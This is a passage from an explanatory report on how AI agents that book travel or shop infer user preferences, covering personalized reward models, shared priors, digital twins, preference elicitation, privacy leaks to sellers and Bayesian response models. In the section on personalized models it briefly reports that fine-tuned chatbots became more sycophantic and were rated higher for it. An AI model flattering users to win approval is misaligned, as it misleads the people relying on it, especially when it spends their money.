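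A choice between two options does not reveal how much the person cares. Doubling the time-pressed traveller's utilities made C the best choice earlier, but it changes none of that traveller's comparisons. A method that sees only anonymous comparisons therefore can't distinguish the original utilities from the doubled ones, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no such method can always recover expected utility. A pooled fit does rank options correctly if the hidden differences behave like independent noise with the same distribution for every option. The flights don't meet this condition, because users disagree much more about A than about B.

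Their remedy is to learn a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single number. In one version, the model gives option a a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), and the probability of choosing a over b becomes

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Options that divide people tend to get a large standard deviation. The researchers tried this on a dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful of two chatbot responses and others the less harmful one. Without being told which instruction applied, the model attributed 53 percent of the variation in utility to the responses themselves, compared with 89 and 77 percent when it trained on each kind of judgment separately. The drop correctly indicated that something was missing from the combined data.

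They also built a second, more cautious version of the model, which scored each response by the low end of its distribution. On prompts designed to elicit a harmful response, this version scored the harmful response higher 13.4 percent of the time, compared with 25.1 percent for an ordinary pooled model. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

For a travel agent, such a model could show that users disagree about flight A, but not which users dislike it or that they would lose $310, because it learns from the same anonymous comparisons. A developer who can store a user identifier with each choice should do so. The remaining difficulty is that most users have made only a few choices.

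### Starting from a shared prior

A shared prior lets an agent use what it knows about other people until it has enough data on the individual. Suppose users value an hour of travel time at $30 on average, with a standard deviation of $15. One user's few bookings suggest $60, with a standard error of $20. The shrinkage formula used earlier for hotels gives the user's own data a weight of 15² / (15² + 20²) = 225 / 625 = 0.36. The combined estimate is

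0.36 × $60 + 0.64 × $30 = $40.80

and its standard deviation is √(225 × 400 / 625) = $12. The agent now treats the user as someone who values an hour at about $41.

Most users gain from this pull towards the average. If a user's true value of an hour is v dollars, the expected squared error is 400 when the agent relies on the user's own data, and 0.36² × 400 + 0.64² × (v − 30)² when it uses the shared prior. The shared prior gives a smaller error if v is within about $29 of the average, which covers 95 percent of users if values are normally distributed. The other 5 percent would get a more accurate estimate from their own data alone.

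An inaccurate model can lead the agent to make costly decisions for unusual users. Suppose a nonstop flight saves three hours and costs $150 more, so it is worth buying for anyone who values an hour above $50. A typical user who values an hour at $30 loses $60 if the agent buys it, while an unusual user who values an hour at $75 loses $75 if the agent doesn't. The table shows how often the agent would choose the wrong flight for each user, assuming the errors in their data are normally distributed.

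| Estimate the agent uses | User at $30 an hour | User at $75 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| User's own data | 16% | 11% |
| Shared prior | 0.3% | 70% |
| Shared prior, adjustment capped at $20 | 2% | 40% |

Under these assumptions, only about one user in 740 is at $75 or more, but a service with 10 million users would have about 13,500 such users. Because they are such a small share, the shared prior looks excellent when results are averaged across users.

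Statisticians have long known about this conflict. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) describes an estimator that James and Stein introduced in 1961. For several quantities estimated together, its expected total squared error is always lower than the sample mean's, but individual estimates can still get worse. Statisticians call this the Clemente problem, after the baseball player Roberto Clemente, who batted so well that pulling his average towards other players' underrated him.

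One solution is to limit how far the prior moves an estimate, as in the table's last row. With a cap of $20, the agent makes a few more mistakes for typical users but many fewer for unusual ones. A prior that widens for extreme estimates, like that of Mudd and colleagues, has a similar effect. More data also helps. Four times as many bookings would halve the standard error and raise the average estimate for the $75 user from $46 to $61, enough for the agent to book the nonstop.

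### Measured gains from personalized models

Chatbot developers have tried the same approach on a larger scale. A reward model scores an AI system's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them, and a personalized reward model can score the same response differently for different users. Many personalized models combine a component shared by all users with a small adjustment for each person.

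The gains look small in the most direct test with real people. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, used PRISM, a dataset of ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to chatbot responses. They fine-tuned one copy of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on everyone's ratings together. They fine-tuned another on the same ratings with an additional learned code for each user. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and compared four chatbots without knowing which was which:

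| Chatbot | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with individual codes | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Generic model | 22.0% |
| Generic model given a description of the user | 17.7% |

After longer conversations, participants rated the individually tuned model 5.78 points above the generic one on a 100-point scale. They rated the pooled model 4.33 points above the generic one, so about three quarters of the improvement came from learning what people in general like. The model given a description of the user did worse than the one given no information about the user. Much of this gap came from its shorter answers, since participants tended to prefer long ones. Both fine-tuned models also became more sycophantic. Participants gave higher ratings for this, but they might not want it in an agent that spends their money.

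*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) fitted each user's weights as a population term plus a personal deviation, then measured the effect of setting every deviation to zero. On Community Alignment, another dataset of real people's choices between responses, this changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The population term improved on the original reward model by three points, and the gain was just as large for people whose choices were not used to fit it. For new users with only five recorded choices, fitting a personal deviation reduced accuracy by 1.2 points because it mostly fitted noise.

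The method can detect individual preferences when they are strong enough. On artificial users designed to have different tastes, a model fitted to the right user was 40 percentage points more accurate than one fitted to another user. The method may have missed weaker or more complicated preferences in the real data. People may also disagree less about what makes a good chatbot answer than about whether to pay for a nonstop flight, so personalization could help more with an agent that books travel.

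Some published gains are much larger. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports accuracies of 93.8 and 94.6 percent on two test sets, where an existing reward model scored 67.8 and 69.2. Such high accuracy depends partly on how consistently the test's preferences follow a pattern. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes three widely used benchmarks with artificial users. Two construct preferences from different dimensions of response quality, and the third simulates people by combining existing reward models. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of user-specific preferences, Gemini 3 Flash was the best frontier model tested and scored below 76 percent in every subject area.

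A developer should compare a personalized model with a good pooled one rather than with random guessing, which is too easy to beat. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that ordinary reward models predict about 63 percent of choices on PRISM and 67 to 71 percent on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. The comparison also has to use correct data. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce the published accuracy of LoRe, an earlier personalization method, and LoRe's developers told them that a bug in the released preprocessing code had affected the numbers.

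### Users who accept the default

A user can always correct a poor starting model by explaining what they want, but explaining takes effort. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model how people decide whether to bother. Each user has a preferred output θ, and preferences are normally distributed across the population. The user sends the AI a message about θ, which can be vague or precise. The AI combines it with the population average by the same weighted formula as in the shared-prior calculation, giving vague messages less weight. The user chooses the precision that minimizes

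expected squared mismatch + λ × information sent

where λ is the cost of communicating. Users can also do the task themselves at a fixed cost.

People with common preferences tell the AI nothing about their preferences and accept the default, which is the population average. People with more unusual preferences explain them, and those with the most unusual preferences may give up on the AI. The mismatch is worst for people who differ noticeably from the average but not quite enough to make an explanation worthwhile.

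Castro and colleagues plot a case that can be rescaled to the travel example. Users who value an hour at between $17 and $43, who make up 61 percent of the population, then tell the agent nothing, and it assumes $30 for all of them. The estimate is $13 too low for a user at $43, but typically off by only about $9 for a user at $60, who makes the effort to explain.

When everyone uses the AI, its outputs vary less than people's preferences do. This happens even when the AI makes no mistakes, and users in the model accept it because it saves them time. Those users also know exactly what the AI will do by default, but a new user of a shopping agent does not. In practice, some people will probably accept a default they would have corrected if they had seen the alternatives.

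If the AI's prior is narrower than the real distribution of preferences, because its training data underrepresent unusual tastes, people with those tastes have to explain more to get a good result. People with common tastes gain little from the narrower prior, since most of them were accepting the default anyway. Castro and colleagues find that a prior somewhat wider than the real distribution can improve average welfare when everyone uses the AI. A deployer that fits its prior to past customers may therefore want to widen it.

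Homogenization can also worsen over time. If developers train the next version on the AI's own outputs, its prior becomes narrower and unusual users have to explain even more. When preferences have a limited range and nobody can opt out, the outputs eventually collapse to a single point. In simulations, adding human-made examples to the training data slowed homogenization, especially when the examples reflected distinctive tastes. The developer of an AI travel agent could take a similar precaution by not counting every default booking as evidence that the user wanted it.

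### Predicting a person from a profile

Users might not have to explain their preferences if a language model could infer them from information they had already given. Researchers test this with "digital twins", language models that are given a person's earlier answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would.

Early results looked encouraging. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes interview-based twins that scored 0.83 on a large social survey, where 1 means a twin matches a person's answers as well as the person matches their own earlier answers. Adding survey data raised the score to 0.86, while twins built only from demographics scored 0.74. Twin-2K-500 built twins of 2,058 Americans from about 500 answers each and reported a score of 0.88.

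Such scores can be high even if the twin contains no information about the individual. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared twins with a baseline that predicts other people's average answer for everyone. The baseline scored higher in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In Twin-2K-500, it reached 92.6 percent of people's consistency with themselves, against 89.0 percent for the twins. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise finds that a low average error is not evidence that a model can predict individuals, because many models' answers stay close to their predictions for people in general.

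*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested the Twin-2K-500 twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. Correlation measures how well the twins distinguish one person from another.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
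| About 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers scored 0.629 for accuracy. The full profile helped tell people apart, but the twins' answers were still closer to those of the model with no profile than to the real people's. The twins were also less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or strong political views, so an agent may misjudge even users it has plenty of data about. A deployer would notice this only by measuring accuracy separately for such groups.

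People's inconsistency explains only part of the failure. Ahn and colleagues separated stable opinions from noise using questions that participants had answered twice. About 61 percent of the variation around the average answer was stable. Most of that came from opinions on particular questions, such as liking jazz or disliking cilantro, rather than from a general tendency to give high or low answers. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent of it. For a shopping agent, one previous choice between similar flights may therefore be more useful than a long personality profile.

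In Twin-2K-500, a regression also explained more of the individual differences than the language model did from the same records, 15.4 percent compared with 5.3 percent. The regression was trained on other participants' answers to each target question, while the language model was given nobody's answers to it. A deployer with a large booking history has the same advantage and can train a regression on other users' choices.

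Predictions of purchases are similarly limited. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, asked language models whether particular people would buy particular products at a stated price. With the full survey history, the models were right 56 to 61 percent of the time. A short profile built from seven answers about spending habits and attitudes to brands raised one model to about 62 percent. When asked twice, the participants gave the same answer 85 percent of the time. The test covered only 30 people and 20 products. In a larger experiment with 100 people, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, also found that selecting the right information matters. Organizing the histories into background, decision style and values improved accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points over the raw history, mostly because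 of the part about values.

These experiments used models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, which are weaker than the best models of December 2026. Newer models may infer more from a profile, but they cannot infer a preference that nothing in the profile indicates.

Even a weak profile has some value if the agent treats it as weak evidence. Suppose 70 percent of travellers are savers and a profile identifies a traveller's type correctly 62 percent of the time. If a traveller is labelled time-pressed, the probability that they are a saver falls to 59 percent, and the agent should book C. If they are labelled a saver, the probability rises only to 79 percent, and the agent should still book B. Average utility rises from 54 without the profile to about 60. An agent that took the profile as fact would book A for everyone labelled a saver. It would average only 56, and 11 percent of all users would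 be time-pressed travellers stuck with the long layover. If the profile were right 85 percent of the time, the agent could safely book A for everyone labelled a saver, and average utility would reach 94.

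## Collecting preferences through instructions, choices and conversation

A profile gives an agent only indirect evidence of what a user wants. The user's instructions, choices and conversation give more direct evidence, and researchers call gathering preference information in any of these ways elicitation. Economists call preferences "stated" when people describe what they want and "revealed" when an observer infers it from their choices.

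| Channel | What it can reveal | Cost to the user | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Anything the user can put into words, including new circumstances | Working out what to mention, and writing it | The user leaves out something important, or the agent misreads it |
| Past choices | How the user traded money against time | No extra effort | The reasons have changed, or an employer was paying |
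| Choices posed by the agent | Trade-offs that past choices don't cover | A few seconds each | The options are artificial, or everyone would choose the same one |
| Conversation | Reasons, exceptions and gaps in the user's knowledge | Several minutes of attention | The agent's wording and examples influence the answers |

Developers often combine them. In Project Deal, for example, Anthropic turned a conversation with each participant into written instructions.

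### Stating preferences and showing them

Ellis and Huang compared instructions with choices in the online experiment behind *Should I State or Should I Show?*. Each subject chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The lotteries paid different amounts with different probabilities. Subjects then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them, and could look back at their own choices while writing. They had good reason to write carefully, because an agent's decision could determine their bonus. Finally, they made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. After excluding people who had written nothing informative or had pasted in text, the researchers set up two agents for each of the remaining 267 subjects, both running on Claude Opus 4.5. One agent received the subject's first 13 choices and the other received the prompt.

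| Basis for the prediction | Later choices predicted |
|---|---|
| No information about the subject | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the subject's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model of risk, fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Two choices from the harder pairs were enough to match the subject's prompt. The prompts seem to have done worse because people found them difficult to write. When Claude followed the same instructions to write a prompt from the same 13 choices, the difference between the prompt and the choices was no longer statistically significant. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, while the subjects' averaged 239. An agent could therefore draft instructions from a user's past bookings and let the user correct them, although the quality of the draft matters. In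 a repeat of the analysis with GPT-5.4, the AI-written prompts predicted only 71 percent of choices, no better than the subjects' own.

Choices had the largest advantage over prompts for people whose decisions departed from standard theory. Some subjects prefer a guaranteed payment to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger payment to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, so someone who maximizes expected utility would not switch. Each additional such reversal lowered the accuracy of prompts by 4.1 percentage points and that of choices by 2.6. Among people with no reversals, prompts and choices did about equally well. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with reversals have more complicated preferences, which they can act on more easily than they can describe.

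The three-point gap amounts to less than half a decision per person out of 13. It looks larger when compared with what each method added. An agent can predict 65 percent of decisions without knowing anything about the person, and choices raised this by nine points while prompts raised it by six. But the later lotteries closely resembled the earlier ones, which favours choices. A flight can differ from every flight the user has booked before, and past bookings contain nothing about a parent who fell ill last week. The experiment also counts every wrong prediction equally, even when the two lotteries were almost equally attractive. And it measures accuracy against people's later choices, so it can't show whether they chose well.

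Written descriptions can also work well when there are too many options to compare one by one. In an experiment described in an abstract published by the American Economic Association, a language model converted people's free-text descriptions into utilities, which the researchers used to allocate options among the participants. In highly congested markets, participants preferred these matches to those from simpler methods.

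Letting users pick the channel may not help much. Ellis and Huang asked subjects which of the two agents should decide for them. Excluding ties, 56 percent picked the one that turned out to be more accurate, not significantly better than chance. Luck explains some of this, because one decision out of 13 shifts an agent's score by almost eight percentage points, so the truly better agent will often score lower. But subjects also greatly overestimated the difference between the agents. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a bargaining experiment with 243 people. Participants preferred an AI adviser, although groups earned most when they could let an AI bargain for them.

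An agent that has both instructions and past choices needs a rule for when they conflict. In about a quarter of the lottery decisions, the prompt and the choices led to different predictions. When given both, Claude followed the prompt in 67 percent of its conflicting cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49 percent of its conflicting cases. If a developer sets no rule, the result depends on the underlying model, so switching models could change what the agent buys.

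### Some people instruct agents better than others

Two users who want the same thing can get different results because one writes better instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra measured this in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) by giving every participant the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that would bargain over a used Toyota Camry, once as the buyer and once as the seller. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal would gain them $4,000 in total, split according to the price. Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions, could run as many trial negotiations as they liked, and earned a bonus that rose with their agents' gains.

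Results varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people negotiated for themselves, so the agents did not make everyone equally good at bargaining. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17 percent of the variation, although the agents had no information about the participants beyond their instructions. Gender and personality both predicted results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between humans. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own goal "machine fluency" and expect it to become a new source of inequality. More capable models made little difference in their tests.

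The experiment gave participants a goal, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted. Real users have to, so their results could vary more. But a shopping agent can ask users to clarify vague instructions, while the agents in the experiment had to use whatever participants had submitted.

People also mix up what they want with how they think the agent should get it. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a contest in which entrants wrote prompts for agents that held more than 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warm instructions reached deals more often but claimed less of the value in those deals, while dominant agents claimed more. The warm agents generally did better than the cold or ruthless ones, although Curhan told MIT Sloan that the conventional wisdom had been "Why be polite to a machine?" A user who writes "be ruthless" probably wants a low price and is guessing that ruthlessness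 will achieve it. If the agent stores the phrase as a preference, it may lose a deal that the user would have liked.

### Users who have not formed a preference yet

Instructions and choices assume that the user already has a preference to convey. Someone buying their first hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, and so can't say what depth they want. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) proposes CoPref, a model of such users. In CoPref, each user starts with preferences about only a few features and forms others when the agent does something that helps them do so.

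CoPref sorts product features into three categories borrowed from the economics of information. Users can already judge search features, such as price or size, so a question is enough. For experience features, such as the cut of a neckline, they need to see examples before they know what they like. For credence features, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, they need an explanation. A feature's category depends on the user. A tailor, for example, can answer questions about fabric that most shoppers can't.

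The researchers tested these ideas with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. All of them asked for help at least once. They stated a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent of the time after an explanation. This is fairly weak evidence, because any written answer counted as a preference and the study had no comparison group that was asked the same question twice without help.

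Older shopping tools already used examples in this way. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011) describes systems that show an available option and invite a criticism, such as "I like this but cheaper". Some add each criticism to an explicit preference model that they can reuse for later purchases. A travel agent could show flight B without asking about baggage, and learn that baggage matters from the reply "like this, but I need to check a bag".

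To test current models, Saracay and colleagues built the CoShop benchmark from records of real people's clothes purchases and their film and book ratings. Each simulated user has a target item, the last thing the real person bought or rated highly. The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the user then picks the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 percent of the time when it received the complete preferences at the start, but only 27.6 percent of the time when it had to help the user develop them. In the second condition, the best result for any of the five models in any category was GPT-5.2's 56 percent on clothes. GPT-5.2 had included the target in its recommendations 65 percent of the time, so some users were shown the right item and didn't recognize it.

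The models asked many questions, but no model explained technical features unprompted. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 only asked the user to confirm something they had already said. The agents often showed examples but described them using features the user had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36 to 46 percent.

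Newer models may explain more. Part of the benchmark's conclusion is also built into its design, because its simulated users can't form a preference about a credence feature without an explanation. The benchmark sorts features using purchase statistics, which sometimes gives odd results. For example, a book's author counts as a credence feature for every simulated reader, although few people need an explanation to say which authors they like.

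### When helping becomes steering

An agent that helps someone form a preference also influences which preference they form. Suppose a traveller has never thought about booking a trip as two separate tickets. The agent can explain that if the first flight is late, the second airline may owe them nothing, or it can describe a family who missed their connection and spent Christmas Eve on an airport floor. Both might be accurate, but the story will probably make the traveller willing to pay more for a single ticket. CoShop can't measure this effect because its users have a fixed target from the start and never revise a preference once they form it.

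Saying nothing would also influence the traveller, who would compare flights by whatever the listing displays most prominently, usually the fare, and might learn about separate tickets only after missing a connection. Briefly explaining a risk that could change the decision is therefore easier to defend than leaving it out.

A developer can also check for steering by randomly varying the order and wording of examples among similar users. If those who see the nonstop first end up paying much more to save an hour, the order is shaping their preferences. The agent can also choose which features to explain based on how much they could matter to different kinds of traveller, regardless of which seller would benefit. This would prevent it from asking only about a sponsored product's strengths.

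These checks can't establish what a traveller "really" wanted if the traveller had no preference beforehand. If two fair explanations lead the same person to different choices, there is no correct answer for the agent to find, and it should probably show both explanations and let the user decide.

### Combining conversation with a choice of questions

A language model may not consistently track its uncertainty about a user's preferences during a conversation. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model for the conversation and a separate program to keep the probabilities of 200 candidate sets of weights. Each set specifies how important each dimension, such as risk tolerance or fees, is to the user, and so ranks all the available options.

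GUIDE can ask the user to choose between two options, say which of two dimensions matters more, or confirm a rule such as "never more than this much risk". It first spends at least two turns finding out which dimensions matter. It then works out, for each possible question, how much the answer would be expected to reduce its uncertainty about the user's ranking. It measures that uncertainty by entropy:

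H = −Σ P(r) log P(r)

where P(r) is the total probability of the candidates that produce ranking r. The language model puts the highest-scoring question into words. If the user writes freely instead, the model scores how strongly the statement bears on each dimension, and the program turns those scores into a limited adjustment of the probabilities. All the evidence therefore ends up in one posterior.

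A saver ranks the three flights A, B, C, and a time-pressed traveller ranks them C, B, A. If the agent puts the probability that the user is a saver at 0.7, the entropy is 0.88 bits. The agent could ask whether the user would pay extra to avoid the layover. If 10 percent of savers and 90 percent of time-pressed travellers would say yes, a yes lowers the probability of "saver" to 0.21 and a no raises it to 0.95. The average entropy after the answer is 0.43 bits, so the question removes about half of the uncertainty. Asking whether the user would like the same flight for less money removes none, because everyone would say yes.

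Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on a catalogue of 75 investment portfolios, with five kinds of simulated investor. After one turn, its average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN and 0.651 for PEBOL, two earlier systems that also use Bayesian methods. After five turns, GUIDE's regret was 0.038, more than 90 percent lower than either of theirs. Most of the initial advantage came from a prior based on a survey of US investors and from the search for relevant dimensions. A version that kept both but only asked users to choose between options had nearly the same initial regret, 0.279.

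Asking more kinds of question helped only up to a point. After the fifth turn, GUIDE's regret fluctuated, and for two of the investors the version restricted to choices ended with lower regret. The researchers think a late question of a different kind can make an already good estimate worse. Deciding when to stop asking is therefore a separate problem from deciding what kind of question to ask.

The comparison with OPEN and PEBOL also gave GUIDE two advantages. GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7 while the other two ran on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and the simulated investors had linear utility functions, which GUIDE assumes. GUIDE's lead over language models working alone was smaller. It reached its lowest regret sooner than they did for two of the five investors and was competitive for the others. Tiwari and colleagues have not yet tested it with people, who may contradict themselves or lose patience.

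### Which decisions reveal the most

An agent that learns from past behaviour can't choose the questions, but it can work out which decisions are most informative. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that people's decisions can reveal more about their preferences when they don't know which option will turn out to be right. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who tested negative on a perfectly accurate test, so that decision reveals nothing about how someone weighs public health against individual freedom. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, people with different values may decide differently.

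Inverse decision theory is a method for inferring how bad a person considers each of two possible mistakes. For example, a user might be deciding whether to take an earlier train to the airport. Let q be the probability that the later train would make them miss the flight. Let c be the loss from taking the earlier train unnecessarily and 1 − c the loss from missing the flight, on a scale where the two add up to 1. The expected loss is c(1 − q) for the earlier train and (1 − c)q for the later one, so the user should take the earlier train whenever q is at least c.

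An agent can therefore estimate c by finding the probability of missing the flight at which the user switches to the earlier train. If they take the later train when the risk is 8 percent and the earlier one when it is 10 percent, c is between 0.08 and 0.10, so missing the flight is roughly ten times as bad for them as an unnecessary early start. If the agent only sees days when the later train was certain to arrive in time or certain to be late, c could be anything between 0 and 1.

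The number of decisions needed to estimate c to within ε is proportional to 1/(pε), where p is the density of observed cases near the switching point. Halving the error takes twice as many decisions, compared with four times as many measurements for an ordinary average. But if only a tenth as many cases fall near the switching point, the agent needs ten times as many decisions. For a related reason, Ellis and Huang's agent probably learned more from the harder lottery pairs than from the easy ones, since nearly everyone makes the same choice when one lottery is plainly better.

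This result assumes that the agent knows the probabilities the user faced and that the user responded to them correctly. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can sometimes still recover c when people ignore some of the available information, even if the observer doesn't know which part. Misjudged risks are harder for an agent that books travel to handle. A user who wrongly believes that the trains are always late will behave like one who hates missing flights, and the agent may keep booking them needlessly long connections.

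### What sellers can learn from the agent

An agent that knows more about its user can reveal more to a seller through its behaviour. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested whether a seller could infer a shopper's willingness to pay, the highest price at which they would still buy. A buyer's agent shopped for headphones by talking with a seller's agent, and a third AI read the conversation and estimated the buyer's limit. In one condition, the buyer's agent had a description of a person, such as a graduate student or an audiophile, but no budget. In another, it had only a dollar budget and an instruction to keep it secret. The researchers ran 60 conversations for each of six spending levels in both conditions, then tried to remove the clues to the buyer's limit.

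| Condition | Estimate for a $50 shopper | Estimate for a $500 shopper | Rise in estimate per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the person | $88 | $510 | $1.00 |
| Description without financial words | $142 | $520 | $0.85 |
| Personal details deleted from the conversation | $91 | $486 | $0.93 |
| Secret budget only | $111 | $222 | $0.21 |

Deleting personal details made little difference because the way the agent shopped still revealed what kind of buyer it was acting for. An agent acting for the student deliberated over a $40 price difference, while one acting for the audiophile asked about technical specifications and didn't object to a $400 price. The agent had not disobeyed any instruction, so telling it to be discreet would probably not prevent this.

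The researchers assumed how much each kind of person would pay. The experiment therefore shows that one AI can work out the spending level that a description suggests to another AI, which may differ from what a real graduate student would spend. All the agents ran on the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and may have shared the same stereotypes. Alavi and Nozari argue on theoretical grounds that other models would behave similarly, but they did not test any.

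A leak of a user's preferences could lose them money even if their agent has estimated those preferences perfectly. For a time-pressed traveller, the nonstop flight, C, is worth $160 after the fare, and the next best flight, B, is worth $40. An airline that recognized this traveller and could set a personal fare could charge them almost $120 more for C before they switched to B. A developer who measured only regret would miss this loss, because C would still be the best flight on the list and regret would be zero.

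Alavi and Nozari propose three defences, which they have not tested. An intermediary could turn the user's description into a generic request before any seller sees it, the agent could present different personas in different sessions, or a service could pool many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a person. Each sacrifices some personalization or consistency. For flights, a generic request need not sacrifice much personalization, since the agent can ask for the full list of fares and rank them privately. Generic requests are harder to use for a used car or a custom sofa, because the agent can't get an offer without discussing what its user wants.

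## Turning what the user says and does into an estimate

In Alavi and Nozari's experiment, an AI inferred a shopper's spending limit from a conversation. A user's own agent makes the same kind of inference whenever the user answers a question or picks a flight. The agent can use Bayes' rule to update its estimate, but if it has a poor model of how the user's preferences affect their answers and choices, more evidence can make it more confident in a wrong estimate.

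### The logistic response model

The usual choice is the logistic model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to any number of options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a version in which a user with utility function u picks option a from a set S with probability

P(a | u, S) = exp(β u(a)) / Σ exp(β u(a′))

where the sum runs over every option a′ in S. The noise parameter β sets how strongly differences in utility affect the choice. If β is 0, the user picks at random. As β grows, the user picks the best option more and more reliably.

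Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user being a saver, then sees the user pick flight A over flight B. A is worth $40 more than B to a saver and $190 less to a time-pressed traveller.

| β, per dollar | Savers who pick A | Time-pressed travellers who pick A | Probability of "saver" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 13% | 0.915 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 0.007% | 0.99996 |

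The same click can be worthless, fairly good evidence or near proof, depending on the value of β that the developer supplied. Choices among fixed options can't reveal β, because the formula contains only the product of β and u. Someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly looks the same as someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully. Price changes help to separate β from u. If an airline raises one fare by $20 and leaves the others alone, that flight's utility, measured in dollars, falls by 20, and the drop in how often similar users pick it reveals β.

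### Trusting an answer too much

Instead of watching choices, the agent could ask the user whether price or time matters more. Suppose the user's answer indicates "saver", and such answers are right 80 percent of the time for both kinds of traveller. The probability of "saver" then rises from 0.7 to

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62 = 0.903

An agent that assumes answers are right 99 percent of the time reaches a probability of 0.693 / 0.696 = 0.996. Both agents book flight A, so a developer who compared only their bookings would see no difference. But booking A costs a time-pressed traveller $310 in regret, and nearly one in ten of the users who give this answer is time-pressed. The true expected regret is about $30, while the overconfident agent calculates about $1.30. Information can't be worth more than the expected regret it might remove, so the overconfident agent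 stops asking questions.

Overconfidence in the answers can also change the booking. If answers are right only 60 percent of the time, the correct probability is 0.78 and the agent should book B. An agent that assumes 80 percent books A instead, which loses $11 on average. Too little confidence can also lose money, since an agent that assumes 60 percent when answers are right 80 percent of the time books B instead of A and loses about $18.

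Asking the same question again provides weaker evidence than an independent answer would, because a user who misread the question the first time will probably misread it again. Two independent "saver" answers at 80 percent reliability would raise the probability to 0.974 and cut expected regret to about $8. If the second answer merely repeats the first, the probability should stay at 0.903 and expected regret at $30.

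Developers can get an upper limit on the reliability of users' answers by asking some users the same question twice. When two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, one of them must be wrong, unless the user's preference has changed. The shoppers in Deng and colleagues' study contradicted themselves 15 percent of the time, so at least 7.5 percent of their answers were wrong. For questions like theirs, it is too optimistic to assume 99 percent reliability. Reliability could be well below even 92.5 percent, because this check misses mistakes that a user makes both times.

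### When a small error in the response model stays small

No response model is exactly right, so developers need to know how much accuracy they need. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure the error in a response model by its KL divergence from real behaviour. For one decision, this is

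D = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

where p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a and q(a) is the probability that the model assigns to it. Assuming 99 percent reliability when the truth is 80 gives a divergence of 0.43, while assuming 85 percent gives only 0.009. With 85 percent, the agent in the flight example calculates an expected regret of $22, which is reasonably close to the true $30.

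The discouraging result concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as typing in a maximum fare. For any assumed model of users' behaviour and any set of observations, their true behaviour could differ arbitrarily little from the model and still lead to a huge error in the inferred preferences. Suppose a user types $217.43. People with one unusual set of preferences might type exactly that figure a billion times as often as the model predicts, but still so rarely that the model is almost perfect overall. The figure is then almost conclusive evidence that the user has those preferences, but the agent treats it as an ordinary answer. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the true behaviour has to deviate from the model at exactly the points the agent happened to observe.

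The encouraging result is an upper limit on the error. If θ stands for the numbers that describe the user's preferences, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

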